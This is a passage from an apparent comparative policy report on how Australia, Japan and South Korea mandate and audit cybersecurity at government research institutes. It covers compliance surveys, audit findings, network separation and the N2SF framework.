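If results in each strategy were independent, about 0.7 per cent of the 180 bodies, or roughly one, would be expected to reach Level 2 in all of them. About 40 did, so bodies that reached Level 2 in one strategy were more likely to reach it in the others. About 61 bodies had reached Level 2 for multi-factor authentication, and some two-thirds of them had reached it for every other strategy.

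The remaining 140 or so bodies, which make up the majority, averaged 3.4 strategies at Level 2, less than half the number reached by the minority that had them all. Size, money or good management could each explain the split, but the published figures don't distinguish between them. A research institute could belong to either group, so the government-wide average is a poor guide to any one institute's compliance.

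ANAO has repeatedly found that bodies overstate their compliance, so the true share at Level 2 may well be below 22 per cent. ASD's specialists carried out only seven assessments of their own in 2024–25, all at bodies that ASD considered high priority. ASD plans to deliver its 2026 survey report to Parliament by the end of the year.

### How 92 per cent can be "effective"

Home Affairs' assessment of the PSPF for the same year, 2024–25, was far more favourable. According to IDM, 92 per cent of bodies rated their own overall compliance as "effective", and none rated it as low.

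The PSPF assessment covered 100 non-corporate bodies, all bound by the mandate, while ASD's 22 per cent also includes corporate bodies and companies that do not have to follow the Essential Eight. ASD does not give a separate rate for non-corporate bodies, but about 40 of its 180 respondents had reached Level 2. Even if all 40 were among the 101 non-corporate bodies, at least 60 per cent of the bodies bound by the mandate were in breach of it by their own account. The real share was probably higher.

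The bigger difference is that the PSPF rating covers more than technology, so a body can make up for weak technology with good results elsewhere, which it can't do under the Essential Eight. The PSPF covers six areas of security, including how a body classifies and disposes of information, where 96 per cent of bodies were effective. Technology had the lowest result, at 79 per cent. At least 13 of the 100 bodies must therefore have been effective overall without being effective in technology.

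Even the technology rating covers much more than the Essential Eight, including how a body manages its equipment from purchase to disposal and whether it has a cybersecurity programme. Since 79 bodies were rated effective in technology and no more than about 40 had reached Level 2, roughly 40 or more must have been rated effective without meeting the Essential Eight mandate. Both figures may be accurate, but only ASD's measures whether bodies have put the eight strategies in place.

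Bodies also reported full compliance with five orders the government issued that year. One banned the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's products from government systems, another banned the Russian company Kaspersky's security software, and a third required bodies to take stock of their technology. Most of these orders called for a task that an agency could finish. By contrast, agencies have to patch every machine again every few days or weeks, and one neglected server can put an agency out of compliance.

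Home Affairs plans to counter optimism bias by piloting checks of the 2024–25 self-assessments through a new assurance team. Until it publishes the results, the 92 per cent figure is based only on the bodies' own assessments.

### Why bodies fall short

Old technology is the most common obstacle. In 2025, 59 per cent of bodies told ASD that it had affected their ability to implement the Essential Eight, down from 71 per cent a year earlier. Vendors no longer patch many of these systems, and intruders can use an old machine to reach newer ones on the same network.

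When asked for their main reason for keeping such systems, 34 per cent of bodies named a lack of dedicated funding and 30 per cent named the lack of a viable replacement. More money would help the first group fairly quickly. The second group's problem is harder to solve, and research institutes may share it, because a laboratory instrument can outlast the computer that controls it by decades and its software may not run on a newer one.

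Security work in general is also short of money. Although 91 per cent of bodies had planned improvements, only 83 per cent of those had funded them, so about a quarter of all bodies had no funded plan. Staffing causes problems too. The Australian National Audit Office found in 2018 that experienced security managers moved on frequently at all three bodies it examined, and high turnover of IT staff complicated risk management at the Department of Parliamentary Services. Only 45 per cent of bodies gave their administrators special security training every year, down from 51 per cent in 2024.

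Agencies also argue that some of the rules get in the way of their work. In 2018, the Treasury, the National Archives and Geoscience Australia said they understood the danger of macros but had to let staff keep using them to do their jobs. The Department of Parliamentary Services made a similar case in 2019, saying that members of parliament and their staff expected flexibility. ASD itself told the auditors in 2018 that applying all of the Top Four might sometimes be impractical or create new risks, and that other measures could achieve a similar outcome.

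These are fair reasons for an exception, but none of the three bodies had assessed the risk of leaving macros available, and the parliamentary department's substitutes did not cover all of its systems. The auditors objected to these gaps as much as to the missing control.

Weak consequences for non-compliance probably matter as well. ANAO concluded in 2021 that the arrangements for ministers to hold bodies to account were not strong enough to bring about improvement, and recommended that the government strengthen them. The Attorney-General's Department, ASD and Home Affairs each "noted" this recommendation, although they agreed, at least in principle, to the others addressed to them. ASD had told the auditors in 2018 that it was not a regulator.

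### Which research bodies must comply

ANAO notes that the PSPF is only "better practice" for corporate Commonwealth entities and Commonwealth companies. Geoscience Australia and the Bureau of Meteorology are non-corporate, so they must reach Level 2.

Three other major research organisations are corporate entities, each a separate legal person created by its own Act of Parliament, and the mandate does not bind them:

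- the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO), the national science agency, whose work includes AI research
- the Australian Nuclear Science and Technology Organisation (ANSTO), which operates the country's research reactor
- the Australian Institute of Marine Science

The government therefore requires its weather bureau to implement the Essential Eight but lets its nuclear research organisation decide whether to do so. This makes administrative sense, because parliaments set up corporate bodies to give them some independence from ministers, but less sense for security, because an attacker chooses a target for what it holds, regardless of its legal form.

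The heads of all Commonwealth entities, including corporate ones, must by law maintain appropriate systems for managing risk. A corporate body can also adopt the Essential Eight voluntarily, as the Reserve Bank did, but its leaders can later relax or abandon that standard without breaching the PSPF.

Outsiders can learn very little about how well these five organisations comply. Geoscience Australia is the only one that appears in ANAO's cyber audits of 2014 to 2021, and its results date from 2018. The Bureau of Meteorology must answer ASD's survey, and CSIRO, ANSTO and the marine institute may have done so voluntarily, but ASD publishes only combined results. Readers therefore cannot tell from its 22 per cent figure whether CSIRO, which may be the most likely of the five to hold advanced model weights, has reached Level 2.

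## What do Japan's common standards require, and what have audits found?

Japan requires its large public research institutes to follow the same cybersecurity standards as its ministries. These institutes include RIKEN, which does basic research in physics, biology and computing. Australia's comparable agency, CSIRO, falls outside that country's mandate because of its separate legal status. The Japanese standards also cover areas that Australia's Essential Eight leaves out, such as contracts, purchasing and the classification of information. However, they leave more of the detail to each institute, and the public learns much less about how well institutes comply.

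### Which bodies must comply

The Basic Act on Cybersecurity, passed in 2014, tells the national government to write common standards and to evaluate how public bodies apply them. Japanese Law Translation's *The Basic Act on Cybersecurity* (2014) includes the text that preceded an amendment of 2025. In that text, the standards cover three groups:

- national administrative organs, meaning the ministries and the agencies attached to them
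- independent administrative agencies, which the translation calls "incorporated administrative agencies"
- designated corporations, which are other public corporations that the government singles out because a security failure there would affect people's lives or the economy.

The Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters, a group of government ministers, decides the standards and chooses the designated corporations. Before the 2025 amendment, the Chief Cabinet Secretary led it and its members included outside experts. The Prime Minister now leads it, according to the lawyers Shimizu and Ishikawa (清水 and 石川, 2026) in *サイバーセキュリティ戦略本部、「重要インフラのサイバーセキュリティ対策のための統一基準」等を決定*. The National Center of Incident Readiness and Strategy for Cybersecurity (NISC) did the Headquarters' staff work until July 2025, when the National Cybersecurity Office (NCO) replaced it.

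The Act does not name research institutes one by one, so an institute's duties depend on its legal form.

| Body | Legal form | Must it follow the common standards? |
|---|---|---|
| RIKEN | Independent administrative agency | Yes |
| AIST, the industrial science institute | Independent administrative agency | Yes |
| JAXA, the space agency | Independent administrative agency | Yes |
| National universities | National university corporations | No |
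| Inter-university research institutes | Inter-university research institute corporations | No |

RIKEN and AIST both run large public computing systems, so they are plausible places for a Japanese public body to train or store an advanced AI model. A national university with the same model would have weaker obligations. The Act requires universities only to "independently and actively endeavor" to ensure cybersecurity, and requires the government to support them with advice and information because their intellectual property matters to Japan's competitiveness.

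The one firm duty on universities is that a president must respond when the headquarters asks for documents or an explanation, unless there is a justifiable reason not to. The education ministry also gives institutions a checklist, *サイバーセキュリティ対策にかかる実施すべき事項*, which covers subjects including outsourcing, joint research and incident response. In it, the ministry tells each institution to write a security policy and lists the common standards as a reference for doing so, which means a university may copy the standards or depart from them.

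Shimizu and Ishikawa report that in July 2026 the headquarters adopted a yearly plan that groups universities with local governments, small businesses and the medical sector. Under the plan, these organisations are to share staff, know-how and infrastructure. At the same meeting, the headquarters approved separate standards for critical infrastructure, which cover 16 sectors, including finance and ports but not research.

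### How the standards came to cover research agencies

The first common standards applied to ministries. The Information Security Policy Council's *政府機関の情報セキュリティ対策のための統一規範* (2011), the framework that preceded the 2014 Basic Act, covered cabinet bodies, the Imperial Household Agency, and the ministries and their agencies. It applied to civil servants and others working under a ministry's direction, so it excluded the staff of separate corporations such as RIKEN. The version that followed the Act still concerned national administrative organs, according to EU Cyber Direct's *Common Model of Information Security Measures for Government Agencies*.

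In May 2015 attackers stole personal data on about 1.25 million people from the Japan Pension Service. The service held records on much of the population but was a special corporation outside the ministries. Parliament responded by amending the Basic Act in April 2016. The amendment extended the government's network monitoring and incident investigations to independent administrative agencies, and created the category of designated corporations. The headquarters designated the pension service in the first group.

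On 31 August 2016 the Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters adopted the *Common Model of Information Security Measures for Government Agencies and Related Agencies* (2016), a new framework covering all three groups. The pension breach therefore helped bring research institutes under common rules, although the attackers had taken no research. The same history may explain why the standards treat an institute mainly as an office that handles government information. Its staff have to fit telescopes, gene sequencers and experimental software into categories better suited to a pension office.

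### Three layers of documents

The Common Model is the shortest of the three documents, with 23 articles in its 2018 revision. They state the scheme's purpose and scope and the basic measures that each body must take. The Common Standards turn these measures into specific duties, usually assigned to a particular official. The third document, the guideline, explains how to meet each duty, and each body uses it to write its own rules.

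NISC drafted all three, according to *The Guidance on Operations of Information*, an official handbook. The headquarters adopted the first two, but NISC issued the guideline itself, so it can respond to new attacks without waiting for ministers to approve a new edition of the standards. For example, NISC published its *政府機関等の対策基準策定のためのガイドライン* (2021) in July 2021 and partly revised it in December 2022.

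The standards are a minimum. An older government overview, *政府統一基準群について①*, tells ministries to write their own rules that aim for more security than the standards require. Each body must appoint officials with defined security roles and plan how it will improve. The standards bar some combinations of roles so that, for instance, nobody approves their own request.

This arrangement leaves institutes to write more of the detailed rules themselves than the Essential Eight does. ASD's model gives an Australian agency 48 hours to install an urgent patch on an online service. A Japanese institute starts with a general duty and uses the guideline to write a specific rule for its staff. A good security team can use this freedom to fit the rules to its laboratories, but a weak one may write rules that resemble the guideline and change little in practice.

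### What the 2023 edition changed

The headquarters has revised the standards several times. Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters' *Common Standards for Information Security Measures for Government Agencies and Related Agencies* (2018) is available in English, but the fiscal 2023 edition differs from it in important ways. The interior ministry (総務省)'s *NISC政府統一基準（令和５年度）の改定に係る対応について* (2023) compares the new text with the ministry's own security guideline for local governments and identifies five main areas of change: the supply chain, cloud services, software, resilience against attacks, and the management of security across an organisation.

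The standards set stricter rules on contractors and cloud services for information classified as needing confidentiality. Unpublished experimental results would normally need it, unlike a public dataset. The staff who hold the information must classify it, and if a laboratory treats valuable files as routine, the stricter rules do not apply to them.

The rules on outsourcing changed most. They cover any contract under which an outside party handles the body's information, including contracts for surveys, research and testing. For example, a materials institute must follow them when it sends confidential samples and data to a company for analysis. Before it hands anything over, it must decide which information it may share, choose the contractor by set criteria and sign a confidentiality agreement. During the work, it must regularly check that the contractor is carrying out the agreed protections.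 At the end, it must confirm that the contractor has returned or erased the information.

The contract must also require eight kinds of protection, which NISC adapted from a NIST standard for organisations outside the US government that handle its sensitive information:

- the ability to handle security incidents
- identification of users and control of their access
- collection and monitoring of logs
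- physical protection of equipment
- instruction and supervision of staff
- management of assets and assessment of risks
- protection of systems against tampering
- testing and review of the protections themselves.

The Essential Eight omits several of these subjects, including physical protection and the supervision of staff. The Japanese rules also directly address the risk that a thief who cannot break into an institute may try a smaller company that works for it. But they depend on the institute's ability to judge its contractor's security, and an institute that struggles to protect its own network may not notice that a contractor's assurances are unfounded.

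For contracts to build an information system, the body must require security testing and a secure development environment. Its selection criteria must also include measures against unintended changes to the system, such as a backdoor. When a body buys servers or network devices, it must ask for proof that nobody tampered with them during manufacture, but only "where necessary".

The new edition adds rules for zero trust, in which a system continually checks every access request instead of trusting anyone already inside the network. The rules apply only if a body introduces such a system, so an institute can comply without one. It must still regularly check that permissions and security settings are correct on software that controls its other systems, such as the program that manages all staff logins. An intruder who takes over that program can often reach everything else.

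The edition also requires stronger measures against software flaws, including vulnerability testing when a server or workstation goes into service. Officials must periodically review which software they allow on servers. This resembles Australia's yearly review of application control rules, although a review does not by itself block any software.

The 2023 edition stopped treating all systems alike. It requires basic measures for every system and additional protection for more important ones, such as those that run a body's core work. The additional measures include software that analyses logs in real time. Australia's Level 2 requires only "timely" analysis, and only of logs from internet-facing servers, so the Japanese rule is stricter for the systems it covers. Whether it helps a research institute depends on which systems the institute counts as important. If the institute gives priority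 to payroll and email, a server holding unpublished designs may get only the basic measures.

The edition also puts more emphasis on incident response than before. Bodies must assume that an attack will succeed, prepare to restore their systems, and write procedures for incidents in the software that controls other systems. If a contractor suffers a breach or misuses information, the institute must demand a response, which can include suspending the work. The edition also requires measures, such as spare servers and connections, against floods of traffic that knock a service offline. These measures protect a public website but do little to stop someone from quietly copying files.

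Most of the new duties require an official to write a rule, set a criterion or make a check "regularly", without specifying a number of days. To find out whether such a rule protects anything, an auditor has to compare the institute's written rule with what its staff do.

### From the standard to an institute's own rule

For cloud services, for example, the standard requires the official in charge of security to write rules on the kinds of work and information that may go to a cloud service, the criteria for choosing one, the procedure for approving requests, and the appointment of a manager for each service.

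Under the guideline, the institute should choose a service for information that needs confidentiality from the list kept by ISMAP, a government programme that assesses the security of cloud providers. If no listed service meets its needs, the institute may use another, but its chief information security officer must take responsibility for confirming that the service meets ISMAP's requirements. This works much like a compensating control in Australia, except that the institute's own officer judges whether the alternative is good enough.

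A hypothetical independent administrative agency, the Alloy Institute, might have this rule: "Staff may store unpublished measurements only on an ISMAP-listed service, after the head of the department has approved the request. The security office keeps a record of each service and its manager." A scientist who wanted to share measurements through an unlisted service would need the chief officer to examine it first. The Institute would also have to write operating procedures before anyone used the service, and decide how to control access and encrypt the data.

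The rule could still fail. The scientist might classify the measurements as not confidential, or use a free service without telling anyone. The chief officer might approve an unlisted provider without the expertise to assess it. The scientist could also give the wrong person access to a folder, even if ISMAP has shown that the provider runs its service carefully.

The Institute for Global Environmental Strategies (IGES), a research foundation and not an independent administrative agency, based its 2019 security policy, *情報セキュリティポリシー*, on the 2018 standards. The policy covered officers, staff and contractors, and information in IGES's systems, on portable media and on printouts. It also covered details of how the systems are designed and run, which would help an intruder plan an attack.

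For local governments, the interior ministry proposed keeping ISMAP as one of several certifications that cities could consult, partly because the cost of registration might drive some providers out of the market. It also proposed recommending, rather than requiring, that cities protect software that controls other systems, because they would have to buy extra tools. Independent administrative agencies do not get these concessions, although small ones may have the same difficulties.

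### Who checks the research agencies

Under the Basic Act, the headquarters is responsible for evaluating how all three groups apply the standards, including through audits. NCO has inherited two audit methods from NISC. In a management audit, auditors compare a body's rules and practices with the standards. In a penetration test, authorised specialists try to break into its systems. A test covers only the systems and methods that the testers agree on beforehand, and testers have much less time than a patient intruder.

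The Act allows the headquarters to delegate audits of independent administrative agencies to the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), along with investigations into the causes of serious incidents. IPA carries out management audits and penetration tests. Its staff must keep what they learn secret, and they count as public officials under the penal code while they do this work.

IPA is an independent administrative agency that inspects other such agencies. It also hosts Japan's AI Safety Institute, whose functions the government plans to strengthen considerably, according to Shimizu and Ishikawa. If developers give the institute unpublished models to test, IPA will have valuable model weights to protect.

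The Act's text before the 2025 amendment let the head of the headquarters make recommendations to ministries after an evaluation and ask them to report what they had done. This pressure would normally reach a research agency through the ministry that supervises it. The Act sets no penalty for an agency that ignores the standards. Its only criminal penalties are for people who leak or misuse secrets they learn through entrusted work, such as these audits, or through the government's cybersecurity council.

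The 2023 edition is meant to make better use of audit results. When an audit finds a problem that affects a whole organisation, staff must regularly update the chief information security officer on progress in fixing it. Ministries must also set up teams to support the agencies they supervise, and the agencies are to ask these teams for advice on specialist matters. The headquarters probably added these duties because some agencies lacked expertise.

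Shared network monitoring complements the audits by looking for signs of an attack in progress rather than breaches of the rules. NISC's operations team monitored the ministries' networks, and IPA runs a parallel service for independent administrative agencies and designated corporations. A summary of the fiscal 2024 budget, *政府のサイバーセキュリティに関する予算*, lists ¥5.72 billion for the economy ministry to build the next monitoring system for these bodies. That was under 3 per cent of the government's ¥212.6 billion cybersecurity budget, which had grown by more than half in a year.

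One team that watches many institutes can recognise an attack on one and warn the others. A small institute could not afford comparable monitoring on its own. But monitoring at the edge of a network reveals little about what happens inside it, and an intruder who uses a stolen password may look like an employee working from home.

The government has been adding other methods. NISC's *サイバーセキュリティ 2024（2023 年度年次報告・2024 年度年次計画）（案）について* (2024), a draft yearly plan, includes scans for weaknesses in systems exposed to the internet and a protective address-lookup service, which can reveal when a government computer tries to contact a suspicious site. In July 2026 the headquarters adopted a policy on threat hunting, in which specialists search for intruders whom ordinary defences have missed. Shimizu and Ishikawa list independent administrative agencies among the bodies it covers. The government will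 offer them training and analysis of attackers' methods, so much of the hunting may fall to the institutes' own staff.

The policy allows for the possibility that an institute follows the standards and still has an intruder in its network. Intruders have got into both JAXA and AIST. On 13 June 2023, NISC staff also found traces of unauthorised traffic in their own email system. They took the system offline and replaced a device. According to NISC's *内閣サイバーセキュリティセンターの電子メール関連システムからのメールデータの漏えいの可能性について* (2023), the cause was a flaw that the device's maker had not identified. About eight months of emails that NISC had exchanged over the internet, starting in early October 2022, may have leaked. Faster detection might have helped, but a patching deadline would not have, because the maker did not yet know about the flaw.

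### The Board of Audit's 2025 survey

Japan has published few results for individual research agencies, and nothing comparable to ANAO's report on Geoscience Australia. The most informative recent figures come from the Board of Audit, which audits state spending and is independent of the cabinet. The Board had no part in writing the standards, so it had no stake in showing that they work.

The Board surveyed 356 information systems at 40 government institutions over the three years to the end of fiscal 2023, as The Japan Times reported in 2025. It found 58 systems (16 per cent) at 12 institutions (30 per cent) vulnerable to cyberattacks.

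The weaknesses were in two basic controls, managing access rights and verifying users with passwords. In both, the institutions had failed to meet the standards' requirements for preventing the theft or destruction of important information. If an institute does not keep access rights up to date, an account may stay open after its owner has left, or a junior employee may be able to read files that only a few people need. An intruder with one stolen password can then reach much more than the account's owner needed for work.

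The failures were concentrated in 12 of the 40 institutions, which had almost five vulnerable systems each. The Board reported no vulnerable systems at the other 28. The 40 institutions had about nine surveyed systems each, so if the 12 were of average size, more than half of their surveyed systems fell short. That would suggest a problem with how those institutions manage security rather than a few forgotten machines.

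A general lack of money is an unlikely explanation. The 40 institutions spent ¥880 billion running and maintaining their systems over the three years, or about ¥2.5 billion per system. Little of that may have gone to security, and the 12 institutions may have spent less than the rest. But removing old accounts and enforcing password rules cost little compared with running a large government system.

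The Board called on the institutions to take measures in line with the government's standards. Its survey mostly covers the years before the 2023 edition of those standards, so it can't show whether the newer rules have helped. The figures also can't be compared directly with those in ASD's survey, because ASD counts bodies that meet a whole set of requirements, while the Board counted systems with particular weaknesses. A Japanese system without those weaknesses could still fail several Australian requirements.

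It is also unclear whether the survey included any research agency. The Japan Times described the 40 institutions as "including ministries and agencies" and named none of them. "Agencies" could mean only bodies within the central government, such as the tax agency, or also include independent administrative agencies such as RIKEN and AIST. The survey shows that some government institutions neglected basic controls that the standards required, despite NISC's compliance audits, but it does not show how well the research institutes control access to their own data.

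## How does South Korea's intelligence service oversee state research institutes?

South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) writes the cybersecurity rules for public bodies, reviews their new systems, watches for attacks on them and grades many of them every year. It comes close to being a regulator, whereas Australia's ASD, also an intelligence agency, told auditors in 2018 that it was not one. State research institutes also answer to the science ministry, which inspects them separately. About a quarter of the bodies the ministry inspected had received an "insufficient" rating for three or four years in a row.

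### The presidential decree

The NIS does this work under a presidential decree, the Cybersecurity Regulations, which the government issued in December 2020 and amended in March 2024. The amended text, which the National Intelligence Service (2024) administers, has separate articles on:

- which public institutions the NIS oversees (Article 7)
- detailed guidelines (Article 8)
- preventive measures (Article 9)
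- self-diagnosis and checks (Article 12)
- evaluation of institutions' security (Article 13)
- monitoring for attacks (Article 14)
- investigation of incidents (Article 16).

The lawyers Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) write in *Cybersecurity 2026* that the preventive measures apply to state agencies, public institutions, schools and government-funded research institutes. Australia and Japan decide by legal form which bodies must comply, which leaves CSIRO and Japan's national universities outside their mandates. The Korean decree covers state-financed research institutes as a group, so an institute's legal form is less likely to exempt it.

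The detailed requirements are in the NIS's basic guidelines, which are South Korea's baseline. Jeong Kim (2026), in *International Cyber Operations*, describes them as a minimum set of security principles and rules for public institutions, and says the NIS may monitor whether institutions comply.

A revised edition took effect on 1 May 2026. The security company SGA Solutions listed the edition's main requirements in Digital Today's *SGA Solutions steps up support for public security shift ahead of N2SF*. A public body must spend at least 15 per cent of its IT budget on security, and its security staff must number at least 10 per cent of its IT staff. Remote workers and system administrators must use multi-factor authentication. The edition also adds security measures for AI systems and private cloud services.

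The Essential Eight sets no quotas for security budgets or staff. A staffing quota ensures that somebody has the job of protecting the network, and many Korean institutes have had nobody in that job. But an institute with ten IT staff could meet the quota with one security specialist. Australia's Level 2 goes further on logins because it also requires multi-factor authentication when ordinary staff log in to the agency's own systems from the office.

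Under Article 9, the NIS reviews the security of new information systems that public bodies plan and sets security measures for their use of cloud computing. The National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회, 2026), a government body, describes a related procedure for equipment in *보안 취약점 신고·조치·공개 제도(CVD/VDP) 도입 로드맵*. An institute that buys a network device or a security product such as a firewall applies to the NIS for verification, fixes any weaknesses it finds and then puts the product into service. If the product's configuration later changes, the institute must apply again. The law sets no specific penalty for skipping the procedure, but skipping it can indirectly hurt an institute in other government evaluations.

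The committee accepts that these reviews make new systems safer. But it says they do little about flaws found once a system is running, which is when Australia's patching deadlines are meant to apply.

### The science ministry and its monitoring centre

The Ministry of Science and ICT supervises many of the institutes and helps monitor their networks. *National Cybersecurity Law, Governance, and Infrastructure in the Republic of Korea* (Paz, Tejerina and Kang, 2024) describes three layers of monitoring. Each public body monitors its own network. Central government agencies run 44 centres that monitor their affiliated bodies' networks around the clock. The NIS's National Cyber Security Center covers threats to the whole country, gives the other centres techniques for detecting attacks and shares intelligence with them in real time.

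The science ministry's monitoring centre is at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information (KISTI). Its work resembles the shared monitoring that IPA provides for Japan's research agencies, and it also struggles to spot an intruder who uses a real employee's password. But it can also draw on the NIS's intelligence. If a laboratory's computer starts contacting an unfamiliar address abroad, the NIS may already know who uses that address.

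The ministry also sets security targets for its institutes. Bong-su Kim's *Significant Strengthening of Information Security for National Core Technologies* reports that in September 2021, after intruders breached the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, the ministry announced a plan for 25 government-funded institutes and other affiliated bodies. Eight large or urgent cases, including the science university KAIST and the Korea Aerospace Research Institute, would set up dedicated security teams by 2022, and 41 others would follow by 2023. The minimum number of dedicated staff, previously between one and four, would rise to between two and seven. Each body would appoint a senior executive as its security officer and create a separate security budget equal to at least 15 per cent of its IT budget.

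The plan also included the first simulated intrusions at the 25 institutes and a joint exercise with the ministry and the monitoring centre. The ministry raised the weight of security in the institutes' performance evaluations from 1.05 points to 1.5, which gave directors slightly more reason to prioritise it.

### Separating work networks from the internet

The most distinctive Korean rule is network separation, which requires public bodies to keep their staff's work network apart from the one that connects to the internet. Seulgi Son, a Digital Today reporter, wrote in 2026 that the government had maintained this uniform rule for 19 years. In July 2009, attackers flooded Korean websites with traffic, which gave the NIS an opportunity to strengthen government networks. Paz and colleagues connect the separation project with the NIS's response to the attack.

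Under physical separation, an employee has two computers on separate sets of cables, one for work documents and one for browsing the web. Under logical separation, software keeps the two environments apart on shared equipment, which is cheaper but relies on the software having no serious flaws. In both cases, files pass between the networks through a controlled transfer system. The science ministry's 2021 plan prioritized physical separation.

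If an employee opens a malicious attachment on the internet computer, the attacker may take over that machine, but it cannot reach the separate network that holds the unpublished research. Malware that gets onto the work network another way, perhaps on a USB stick, has no direct internet connection for receiving instructions or sending files out. The Essential Eight has no such barrier to data leaving the network, so in this respect the Korean baseline offers more protection against theft.

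Separating the work network from the internet leaves gaps. An insider can carry files out, and an attacker can try to smuggle a program through the transfer system. Letting employees or contractors connect to the work network from home also opens a route into it from the internet.

Network separation is awkward for most office workers and worse for researchers. A scientist may need to download software libraries and public datasets, run calculations on a rented cloud service, and exchange results with a laboratory abroad. On a separated network, each task requires moving files across the boundary or working on the less protected side. Son reports that public employees cannot use generative AI on their work computers. To debug a program with such a tool, a researcher has to copy the program to the internet computer first, and may copy more than the rules allow if in a hurry.

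In 2021 the ministry recognised that some bodies had difficulty separating their networks, so it planned stricter inspections of the security equipment at their internet connections and of the zones open to the outside. This is a compensating control, and it depends on institute staff keeping the equipment properly configured.

### Sorting systems by sensitivity

The NIS is now partly replacing uniform separation with the National Network Security Framework (N2SF). It published version 1.0 of the framework's guideline in September 2025. *The Evolution of Security* (Paek) presents the change as a way to let public officials use ChatGPT. According to *Public Sector Network Security Paradigm Shifts* (Choi, 2026), the NIS wrote the framework into its revised basic guidelines in 2026.

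A public body that adopts N2SF grades its information and systems as confidential, sensitive or open, and applies different controls to each grade. Hyun-ah Kim (2026), in *Igloo Corporation Targets Public Security Market in the N2SF*, says the controls determine who may use the information and where it may be sent. Open information can go on the internet, while confidential information is much more tightly restricted.

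Kang Bong-ho, an executive at FasooAI, which sells data classification software, told Digital Today that sorting data is difficult. Officials already have to mark whether each document they draft falls into one of eight categories that the law on public information exempts from disclosure, but much of the data on their computers and servers has never been sorted. Kang said software can recognise personal information fairly easily because it follows patterns, while other sensitive material is often ambiguous. Kang has an interest in making the task sound difficult, but Son also lists the burden of grading data among the main obstacles to adoption.

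A system that holds information of different grades takes the highest of those grades. For example, if a battery laboratory keeps published measurements and unpublished designs on the same server, it must treat the entire server as sensitive because the designs are sensitive. If it moves the measurements to a separate server, its scientists can analyse them with an outside cloud service while the designs stay under stricter controls.

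But if the laboratory overlooks a folder of designs and grades the server as open, the mistake could put the designs within reach of the internet under N2SF. The old rule of uniform separation would have kept them on the separated work network whether or not anyone had noticed their value. This protection for information that an institute has failed to recognise as valuable is the main security benefit it gives up when it switches to N2SF.

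Digital Today reports industry expectations that the open grade could cover more than 80 per cent of data at agencies that serve the public. Research institutes would probably have a smaller share of open data, because they hold unpublished results and perhaps data from companies. They may still benefit most, since their staff need outside software and computing more than most officials do.

N2SF remains a recommendation, and the government is using several incentives to promote it:

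- In its yearly evaluation, the NIS replaced the item on implementing network separation with one on applying N2SF. The item is worth 5.5 points, with an extra point for bodies that build the new system.
- The finance ministry offers up to 1.5 bonus points for using AI in its evaluation of how public institutions are managed. Since staff cannot use generative AI on a separated work computer, a body effectively needs N2SF to earn them.
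- The Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) has a support programme worth 4.5 billion won.

In June 2026 KISA selected six groups of public bodies and security companies for the programme. The work is due to finish in December. The public bodies Choi names include a ministry, the post office, the expressway corporation and the National Research Foundation. The foundation has a role in research, but none of the named bodies is a laboratory with experimental equipment and scientists who write their own programs. The results may therefore provide little evidence of how N2SF will work in such a laboratory.

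KISA also planned a pilot from July with central government agencies, covering wireless offices and generative AI. KISA officials told Son that public bodies had moved from asking how N2SF works to asking how to take part. But Son doubted that adoption would speed up, because public bodies lacked money and clear standards for the documents they had to produce.

### The yearly NIS evaluation

The NIS grades public bodies under Article 13 of the decree. Each body assesses itself, then NIS inspectors visit to check. In the 2023 round, they used 40 items covering administrative security, technical security and crisis response, according to Asia Economy's *Sojinkong Receives 'Excellent' Rating in NIS Information Security Evaluation*. The small-business agency in that article said it had tightened access to its systems, strengthened its logins and added dedicated staff.

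A score of 60 points or below counts as "poor". The NIS sends the results to the finance and interior ministries and reports them to a cabinet meeting. The results also count towards the government's evaluation of how public institutions are managed. Leaders of these institutions therefore have reason to want a good grade even if they care little about cybersecurity. In Australia, ANAO found that the arrangements for holding agencies to account were too weak to bring about improvement.

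For the 2025 round, the NIS inspected 152 bodies, as Digital Today reported.

| Type of body | "Excellent" in 2024 | "Excellent" in 2025 | "Poor" in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public agencies | 29 | 32 | 0 |
| Central government bodies | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Metropolitan and provincial governments | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The other 114 bodies, three-quarters of the total, fell in between. Public agencies, which include state-owned companies such as the Korea District Heating Corporation, did much better than ministries. One reason may be the money and bonus points attached to their management evaluations. Central government bodies lost their three "excellent" grades partly because they did not adequately control unauthorised devices.

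The six bodies with a "poor" grade were Seoul city, Chungcheongnam-do province and four central bodies: the Korea AeroSpace Administration, the Overseas Koreans Agency, the National Fire Agency and the Korea Communications Commission. The NIS found that the communications commission lacked dedicated security staff. The fire agency and the Overseas Koreans Agency paid too little attention to security throughout their organisations. Seoul had created a dedicated team, but it was too small for the number of systems it had to protect. Chungcheongnam-do had not dealt properly with major weaknesses from the 2024 round, so inspectors appear to check whether bodies have fixed earlier problems.

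Four of the six had also received a "poor" grade the year before. The exceptions were the communications commission, which fell from "average", and the Korea AeroSpace Administration, the national space agency founded in 2024. The space agency may not have built up its security team yet, but foreign intelligence services have an obvious interest in rockets and satellites and can attack a new agency as easily as an old one.

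The NIS names the bodies with poor results and offers them security consulting. ASD refuses to name such bodies for fear of helping attackers. Two of the public agencies that improved from "average" to "excellent" had enlarged their security teams and tightened security at contractors' sites, so a body can raise its grade within a year by assigning more people to security.

For 2026, the NIS planned to focus on disaster recovery and on preventing unauthorised access to important systems. A fire at the government's data centre in 2025 had shown how heavily ministries relied on that centre for backups, and many bodies carried out emergency drills only as a formality. Research institutes that need to protect valuable data from theft stand to gain more from the checks on access than from the work on disaster recovery.

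The published results contain little about research institutes. The National AI Strategy Committee says in one place that the NIS evaluates all public institutions every year, but elsewhere it lists only central government agencies and the bodies attached to them. None of the bodies that Digital Today names is a government-funded research institute. The science ministry's ratings are more informative about those institutes.

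### The ministry's ratings of research institutes

The science ministry carries out its own security inspections. Jo In-chul, a Democratic Party lawmaker, obtained five years of results for 63 affiliated institutions from the ministry and analysed them in September 2025. Asia Economy's *MSIT Affiliated Institutions Receive "Insufficient" Ratings in Information Security Management* reported his findings.

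Eight institutions had received an "insufficient" rating for four consecutive years:

- the Institute for Basic Science
- the Korea Brain Research Institute
- the National Institute of Green Technology
- the Dongnam Institute of Radiological & Medical Sciences
- the Software Policy and Research Institute
- the Korea Nanotechnology Research Society
- the Korea Science Academy of KAIST
- the Busan National Science Museum.

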